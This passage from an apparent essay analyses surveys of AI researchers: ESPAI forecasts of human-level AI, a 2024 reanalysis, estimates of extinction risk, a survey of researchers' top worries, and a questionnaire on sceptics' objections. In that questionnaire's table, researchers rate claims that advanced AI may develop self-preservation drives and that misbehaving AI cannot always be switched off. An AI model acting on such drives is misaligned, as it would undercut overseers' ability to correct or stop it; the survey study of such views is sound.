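The year 2047 comes from a three-step calculation. First, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Under the fixed-probability wording, respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Under the fixed-year wording, they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

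Second, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points so that they can read off a probability for any year. They use a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Third, they average everyone's probabilities for each year. The group's date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose there are only three respondents, and their curves give HLMI a 5%, a 55% and a 90% chance by 2047. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, even though one respondent thinks HLMI is very unlikely by then and another thinks it is very likely.

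In 2023, the combined 50% date was 2040 (17 years away) with the fixed-probability wording and 2057 (34 years away) with the fixed-year wording. Respondents received one wording or the other at random, so the difference is a framing effect. Perhaps a form that mentions 40 years makes a distant date seem normal, but nobody has established the cause. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give them equal weight.

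The wording thus changes the forecast date by more than the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the wording can't have caused that move, because both surveys used both wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. ESPAI therefore measures changes in researchers' forecasts better than it measures the dates they believe in.

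### The gap between tasks and jobs

A separate group of respondents answered the question about the full automation of labour, which concerns occupations instead of tasks. Since every job consists of tasks, it is hard to see which job would remain if machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI or very soon after it, but respondents gave much later dates for full automation than for HLMI.

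| ESPAI | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is already present in the raw answers, so the fitted curves did not cause it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in 2023 the median answer for the chance of each within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

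The questions also differed in that only the HLMI one told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so perhaps the group asked about full automation allowed for wars and bans. The mean probabilities for the same 20 years were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for full automation. If the two events are really the same and a disruption would prevent both, then to explain this gap, respondents must have put the chance of a disruption within 20 years at about 65% (1 − 12.3/34.7), and few people are that pessimistic.

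Another difference is that people asked about full automation first had to forecast the automation of four particular occupations, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common type of answer was a computing or mathematical job. Thinking about the hardest case may well have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues add that some people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about when employers would replace people, despite instructions not to.

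The forecasts for single occupations suggest that asking about an "occupation" affects the answers a good deal. In 2023 the respondents' combined 50% date for machines doing every task better than people was 2047, but their 50% dates for machines doing the jobs of surgeons and AI researchers were later. Someone who reads "surgeon" probably imagines details such as the patient, the operating theatre and the risk of a lawsuit, whereas "every task" brings nothing so definite to mind. These details may have led respondents to think more fully about what automation involves, or to imagine obstacles that the question told them to ignore. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

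Grace and colleagues tried a third method, which supports the earlier date. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But each projection covers a single area, such as speech recognition, and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

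From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation moved 48 years closer, but the expected waits shrank by similar proportions. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, or by 35%. Respondents in both groups apparently reacted to the same news by shortening their expected wait by about a third.

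So researchers do seem to have changed their minds, but few seem to hold a settled belief about the date. Someone with a firm view of when machines will surpass people at everything should give about the same year whether asked about tasks or jobs. Respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. When asked how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from a typical colleague's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

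### The 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers. Adamczewski wrote new code and made four changes to the analysis, and the results show how much a headline date depends on the analyst's choices.

The most technical change made the least difference. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points, with more flexible curves that match all three exactly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Most of the old fits had been acceptable, however, and the combined result hardly changed.

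Adamczewski also took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. A confident minority can change the mean a lot but hardly affects the median. He says he has very low confidence that the median is better, and the choice has a large effect on the result.

Adamczewski's third change was to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and combine them with equal weight. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the famous 2047 date from the same survey. He combined them because, he argues, people will repeat a single number whatever the researchers do, and they have mostly repeated the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither.

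That is a fair complaint about how people use the survey, but the 2073 date averages two sets of answers that contradict each other. If one of the questions misled respondents, averaging reduces the error without removing it. Adamczewski can reply that the original analysis already did this with the fixed-year and fixed-probability wordings. Both dates are defensible summaries and should be reported together.

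The fourth change, which Adamczewski considers the clearest improvement, was to show how far respondents disagreed. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the average curve that showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion. He instead shaded the range covering the middle half of respondents. For automation by 2048, this band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents put the probability below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* called the new analysis an improvement on the old one.

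### Forecasts that events have overtaken

ESPAI also asks about narrower tasks (39 in 2023), and some of these forecasts can already be checked. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories would need less than a year to get AI to do it. About 250 people answered for each task.

The respondents gave AI at least even odds of doing several practical tasks by 2028. These included building a website that handles payments from scratch, given only a set of specifications, and downloading a language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for some purpose) after a one-sentence request. AI could do both by 2026, so these forecasts were about right or a little cautious. Conitzer even got an AI to train a small language model from scratch, which goes further than fine-tuning an existing one, with a single prompt.

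The respondents did much worse on research. Grace and colleagues report that they gave AI a 50% chance within 19 years of carrying out a machine-learning study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference, and a 50% chance within 22 years of routinely proving new theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The last of the 39 tasks was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The respondents put the 50% date for that 27 years away, in 2050.

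In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem in 2012 to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight. The survey item requires the AI to work "without more input from humans", so on a strict reading, whether the proof counts depends on how much help the AI had. Even so, the survey's date was about 24 years too late. By 2026 AI could also write research papers from scratch, sixteen years before the date respondents gave for a good one, though writing a paper is easier than writing one that a leading conference would accept.

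A forecaster who gives even odds by 2050 must also give some chance to 2026, so early arrival alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The mathematics and research forecasts are also linked, since one advance in machine reasoning could make all of them too late. Still, AI researchers were forecasting research, the work they know best. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. In 2023 chatbots wrote fluent prose but made elementary mistakes in arithmetic, and the respondents may have assumed that this pattern would last.

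Experts had begun to change their minds before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but they still disagreed. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of this happening by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%.

None of this proves that 2047 is too late for HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, and an AI that can prove theorems may still be unable to wire a house. Respondents expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before AI solved a famous mathematical problem. Another reason not to apply the same correction to every date is that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, even though they gave an earlier date for HLMI.

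### After 2023

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. The most recent published forecasts from the series, including the 2047 date that people quote as AI researchers' current view, therefore come from autumn 2023 and are more than three years old. The previous round's forecasts were out of date within fourteen months.

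Newer surveys have asked other groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. At AGI-09, a gathering of some of the keenest believers in general AI, the 50% date for Nobel-quality research had been 2045. More than half of the staff also think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers think this about their own jobs. Anthropic's employees see new systems early and use them all day, but their answers can't replace a new survey of authors, because they chose to work for a company that is trying to build such systems and not all of them are researchers.

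The largest recent survey with a more skeptical result was about methods rather than dates. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, an AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that scaling up current approaches, roughly by building bigger models with more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

The panel's question had no date in it, so this result does not show that respondents thought AGI was far away. A researcher who expected someone to find a better method within five years could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. By 2025 companies were training models to work through problems in long chains of reasoning, which one respondent might have called more scaling and another a new idea. If a later system reaches AGI by combining larger models with several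 such additions, the 76% and their critics will probably disagree about who was right.

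## Surveys that ask how likely extinction is

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. This 5% is one of the most quoted numbers about AI risk, and critics have attacked almost every part of the method AI Impacts used to get it.

### The questions and the answers

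Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in two ways. In one, they told every respondent to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to divide a probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The 2022 survey also asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version of the question. One version gave the cause as "future AI advances", and another as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A version introduced in 2023 used the first wording and added "within the next 100 years" at the end.

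| What respondents estimated | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% | 51% |

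Grace and colleagues write in one passage that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of more than 10%. They must mean at least 10%, as they write elsewhere. If 51% had given more than 10% on the wording about control, the median for that wording would have been above 10%, but it was 10%.

A small example shows how the same answers can produce such different figures. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 79%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.2%, and four of the ten researchers gave at least 10%. If the researcher who answered 79% had answered 9% instead, the mean would be 9.2% and only three would have given at least 10%, but the median would still be 5%.

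The real answers about AI advances were just as spread out. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which made the figure sound like an agreed finding.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

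### Why the median stood still

The median stayed steady partly because respondents tend to give round numbers. If many of them answer exactly 5%, a good number can raise or lower their estimates without changing the median. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI did change, falling from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for an extremely good outcome also fell slightly, so respondents were moving away from both extremes. From 2016 to 2023, the median for an extremely good outcome halved from 20% to 10%, so judged by the medians, researchers became less hopeful about HLMI but not more afraid of it.

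An earlier date for HLMI doesn't have to mean a higher risk of extinction. A researcher who thinks HLMI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived can move the date from 2060 to 2047 without changing their estimate of the risk, but one who thinks safety research needs more time should raise that estimate. A change in dates should most directly affect answers to the version of the question with a 100-year limit, but AI Impacts has published only one year of results for that version.

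The direct questions got too few answers in 2022 to show small changes. The mean answer about AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, but with 149 answers in 2022, the margin of error on that change is nearly four percentage points either way.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues got a lower median for an extremely bad outcome, 2%.

Researchers' views on policy may have shifted since 2023. That year, 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ, though, and people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

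### Answers that don't add up

Extinction through a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Yet respondents' median estimate for it was higher in both 2022 and 2023, at 10% against 5%. Grace (2022) suggested that this might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That was reasonable when each question had about 150 answers. In 2023 the gap reappeared in much larger groups, with means of 19.4% and 16.2%. A difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the two wordings had the same effect.

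A more likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" bring a particular story to mind. People often judge a specific story to be more probable than the general event that includes it.

On the HLMI question, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in 2023 was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% on the direct questions. This is puzzling, because an "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction and respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist. The format may have lowered the answers, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and could only raise the probability of disaster by lowering another. Across the different wordings, the highest mean was about twice the lowest.

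### Dietterich's refusal and Grace's replies

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had asked in 2016 how anyone could test the idea of an intelligence explosion, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI would exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion.

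This is a good objection to the question about HLMI's long-run effects, but the direct questions contain no such assumption. A respondent who thought HLMI impossible could answer 0%, and those questions still produced the higher means. It is harder to say whether asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered this and other criticisms in an October 2025 Q&A for AI Impacts. She points out that half the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

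Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism, and that such talk distracted from more urgent problems. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and in a quarter of an hour they almost certainly hadn't. But a stated mechanism might not have lowered the estimates, since the wording that came closest to giving one, about the inability to control AI, produced the highest numbers.

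Critics worry more about the low response rate, which was 15% in 2023. Grace replies that this is normal for a survey sent to so many people, and that a comparable survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a selection effect if other sceptics read the questions and left, as Dietterich did.

In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about an extremely bad outcome, 57.8%, or about 1,563, put the chance at 5% or more. If all 492 had answered and put it below 5%, that share would have dropped to 49% (1,563 of 3,196), and the median would have fallen just below 5%. This assumption is extreme, because people could see only the first three pages without answering, and only the third of these mentioned extinction. Many of the 492 probably left before reaching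 it.

Another 15,000 or so people never opened the survey. The invitation was vague, so most of them had little reason to expect questions about extinction. Grace's best evidence that the survey didn't mainly attract worried researchers comes from respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and people who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm about it. This is a good defense of the sample, but it also means that many of the estimates are first impressions.

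In 2024 her team offered people who declined the survey a quick way to explain why. Only 12 of tens of thousands replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. So some people decline because of their opinions, but nobody knows how many.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were missing from the results. Senior people were less likely to answer, but seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents, though the figure was 48% among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. Mitchell also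 criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adjusting the existing answers can't show what those researchers would have said.

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly focuses on AI risk. Some researchers suspect that this funding influenced the survey questions. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please donors. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias for the funders. Readers have only her word about her motives, but they can check for bias in the questionnaire and anonymised answers, which AI Impacts has published.

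AI Impacts randomly divided respondents among different versions of the extinction question. Critics also complain that this left only a handful of answers to each version, but that is mostly a misunderstanding, because a random quarter of a large sample still represents the whole sample fairly, with a larger margin of error. The complaint is stronger for 2022, when the median of 10% for loss of control came from 162 people.

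Grace's answer about people who dropped out is also stronger for 2023 than for 2022. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and she calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if those who dropped out had been the least worried of all. In 2022 only 73% finished, and the direct question about extinction comes at the end. But the 2023 answers were almost the same, so the 2022 dropouts probably had little effect on the results.

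The last doubt is that people who seldom deal with probabilities may write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell almost a millionfold when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million but wanted to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those numbers stood for tiny risks too. She is probably right that 5% doesn't mean one in a million, but respondents may still be unable to tell 3% from 8%.

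### Language researchers and safety leaders

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They asked whether it was "plausible", rather than how likely it was, that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

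The word "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at 3% could reasonably agree or disagree. The question also covers more than extinction, since an all-out nuclear war might leave many people alive. It leaves out some risks from AI, such as a terrorist using it to design a virus, because the terrorist would be making the decisions. The 36% therefore can't be compared directly with ESPAI's percentages, which measure a different belief.

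The NLP sample also has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues advertised on a mailing list, on Twitter and with stickers at a conference, so respondents were self-selected. The 327 who qualified were about 5% of the target group, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Large majorities thought that NLP research had done the world good and would continue to, but a substantial minority saw a serious danger in the field, a combination also found in ESPAI.

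People who work on existential risk professionally give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors, and nine attendees answered 70% or more.

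Much of this difference is a selection effect that begins with people's choice of career. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into safety work, the safety community has 9 people who say 2% and 20 who say 30%. Its median is 30%, while the median of the whole field is 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The organisers of a summit on existential risk then choose their guests from a community like this.

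A group selected in this way can still be right if its members know the arguments better. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. But a single survey can't show whether thinking about a danger made people worry or worrying made them think about it.

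The summit answers also help explain why ESPAI's forecast dates could change without its risk estimates changing. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

Self-selection can raise the estimates further. Before a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a slightly adapted version of ESPAI's question about AI advances. Their mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, but the adapted question's reference to "unimpeded" AI advances may also have raised their answers, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

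### What a stated probability measures

Nobody will ever be able to score these estimates. If humanity survives, respondents who said 5% and 0.1% will both have expected survival. A stated probability of extinction is better evidence of what the respondent believes than of the actual risk, and only if the question is clear.

Public estimates of extinction risk often lack the details needed to compare them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's number is lower than Williams's, but Irving might be the more worried of the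 two if governments were certain to regulate. A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone the same question, although respondents may still interpret it differently.

Close agreement doesn't make a number reliable either. Kauk put ESPAI's question about AI advances to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than the researchers had, but he thinks they probably didn't judge the matter independently. They had probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Researchers who have never considered the question can likewise repeat ESPAI's 5%, which has become famous and sounds respectable.

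The surveys are most useful as evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. Grace writes that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI does, and that this would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. In 2023, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more on every wording of the question, which a researcher who was sure that AI could not cause extinction would have no reason to do. Even if selection had doubled the share of worried respondents, the true share would still be far too large to call a fringe.

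A respondent who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe doesn't necessarily agree with the people who warn of it, and may think that most public discussion of it is confused. In the same survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

Nobody can calculate expected deaths from the answers either, because respondents estimated extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and nobody knows how much of each person's number was for extinction. Multiplying eight billion people by 5% gives 400 million, and by the mean of 16.2% gives 1.3 billion, but both figures count disempowerment as death. Grace lists the combined estimate among the survey's most serious weaknesses. She suspects extinction was often a small part of it, because some respondents wrote in comments that they had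 other outcomes in mind, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about problems other than human extinction.

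## Surveys and interviews on what worries researchers and why

Some evidence supports Grace's impression that AI researchers worry more about other problems than about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a University College London (UCL) team asked thousands of them what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. Other studies, with far smaller groups, have looked for the reasons behind researchers' worries and doubts.

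### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey. The team collected 43,325 AI articles posted to a preprint site since 2020, found 165,226 authors, and emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. Within a month, 7,595 had started the questionnaire and 5,318 had finished it. The published results cover 4,260 people who finished and consented.

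O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 respondents are 4.3% of the people emailed, which is probably how Grace got her figure of 4% for the same survey. They are a broader group than ESPAI's respondents. Some apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects, and 77% work at universities or research organisations.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, so nobody could choose extinction just because it was on a list. The team tried to sort the 3,718 answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team then discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

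| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list of worries, with about 126 answers, but even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers.

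Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. That is unavoidable with 51 categories, but it affects the 3% figure. Answers about humans losing their power over events had their own category, although ESPAI counts permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Answers about alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want) also counted separately, as did "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". A fear that terrorists would use AI to design a deadly virus would presumably have counted as malicious use.

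The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. The true share of people with such worries is lower if some answers fell into more than one of these categories, and not all of the answers were about catastrophe. One person in the category for superintelligent or sentient AI only called AGI "the most interesting one". Combining categories also raises the figures for other worries. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so researchers were much more likely to mention what people might do with AI than what AI might do by itself.

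### Why 3% and 5% don't contradict each other

The UCL and ESPAI results can both be true, because UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk, while ESPAI's 5% is the probability its median respondent gave to extinction or a similar outcome. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry more about misinformation because they can already see it happening. Their median answer to ESPAI's question would be 5%, and none of them would name existential risk in answer to UCL's. Anna Lind, the invented researcher from the first section, would fit both results.

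Another part of the UCL survey shows how much the form of the question matters. When respondents chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, 77% selected misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), but only 8.8% of the open answers named it as the main worry. The open answers record only what researchers worry about most, so the roughly 97% who didn't name existential risk may still worry about it. Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", but the survey supports only the narrower claim that few researchers put existential risk first.

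A researcher could believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still name fake news as a worry instead. People often worry more about likely problems close at hand than about unlikely disasters, even when the disaster would be far worse. A smoker, for example, may worry more about the rent than about lung cancer. A critic of ESPAI could still question whether respondents believed their estimates, and some may indeed have written 5% without much conviction.

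O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI for a different reason. They think asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. This is a reasonable criticism of how people use the 5% figure. But their own question lets respondents name only one worry, so it doesn't measure how seriously they take any others.

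Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). These differences make sense, since a person who doesn't expect AGI has little reason to fear it and good reason to be annoyed by promises of it. But the great majority of those who thought AGI was inevitable named something other than existential risk or alignment.

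The respondents were also fairly optimistic. Tech Brew reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each and 9% saw more risks. In an official survey of the British public, 28% saw more risks. The benefits researchers selected most often were better access to education (75%) and easier work (72%). Yet they thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey's first report.

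Researchers with this kind of optimism can also be seriously worried. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

### What sceptics object to

In March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asking what they thought. Interviews are a good way to find out why someone rejects an argument, because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. But these interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the opinions date from a time when far fewer people had used a capable language model.

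Severin Field later turned the interviews into a questionnaire, described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as statements that people could agree or disagree with. He reversed some of the objections so that the list wouldn't lean one way.

Most of the objections also appear in the essays of Ng, Brooks and Etzioni. The interviewees thought that AGI was too far away to worry about, that current methods would not produce it, that AI would remain a tool without goals of its own, or that people could always switch it off. Field doesn't report how many interviewees raised each objection, but his survey measured how common the same views were among another group of experts. The last three columns give each group's average agreement, from 1 (strongly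 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
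| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some of his own professional contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. He did the research as part of that fellowship, so most of the safety researchers came from his own programme.

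The groups are very small. Field gives his sample as 111, but his percentages for each profession match a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The averages for safety researchers therefore probably reflect the views of seven or eight people.

Agreement with the last statement in the table is the survey's best-known result, which the abstract rounds to 78%. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could easily agree that the people building AI ought to think about it, so the result doesn't mean that 78% expect a catastrophe. While 77% agreed with that statement, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These answers are consistent, since respondents might think that the danger deserves attention from engineers and that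 newspapers exaggerate it.

Field found that answers tended to cluster around two worldviews, which he calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought AI would remain a tool were more likely to think that they could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. The labels are useful, but many people seem to hold some of each view, and answers about the moral status of AI hardly fit either cluster.

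Some respondents also wrote down their reasons. One thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. Another said the real problem was unethical corporations rather than evil AI. One participant made much the same complaint as Brooks did with his iPod. Having just read a forecast based on extending a trend, the participant objected that, by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually be smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics.

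### Whether doubt comes from unfamiliarity

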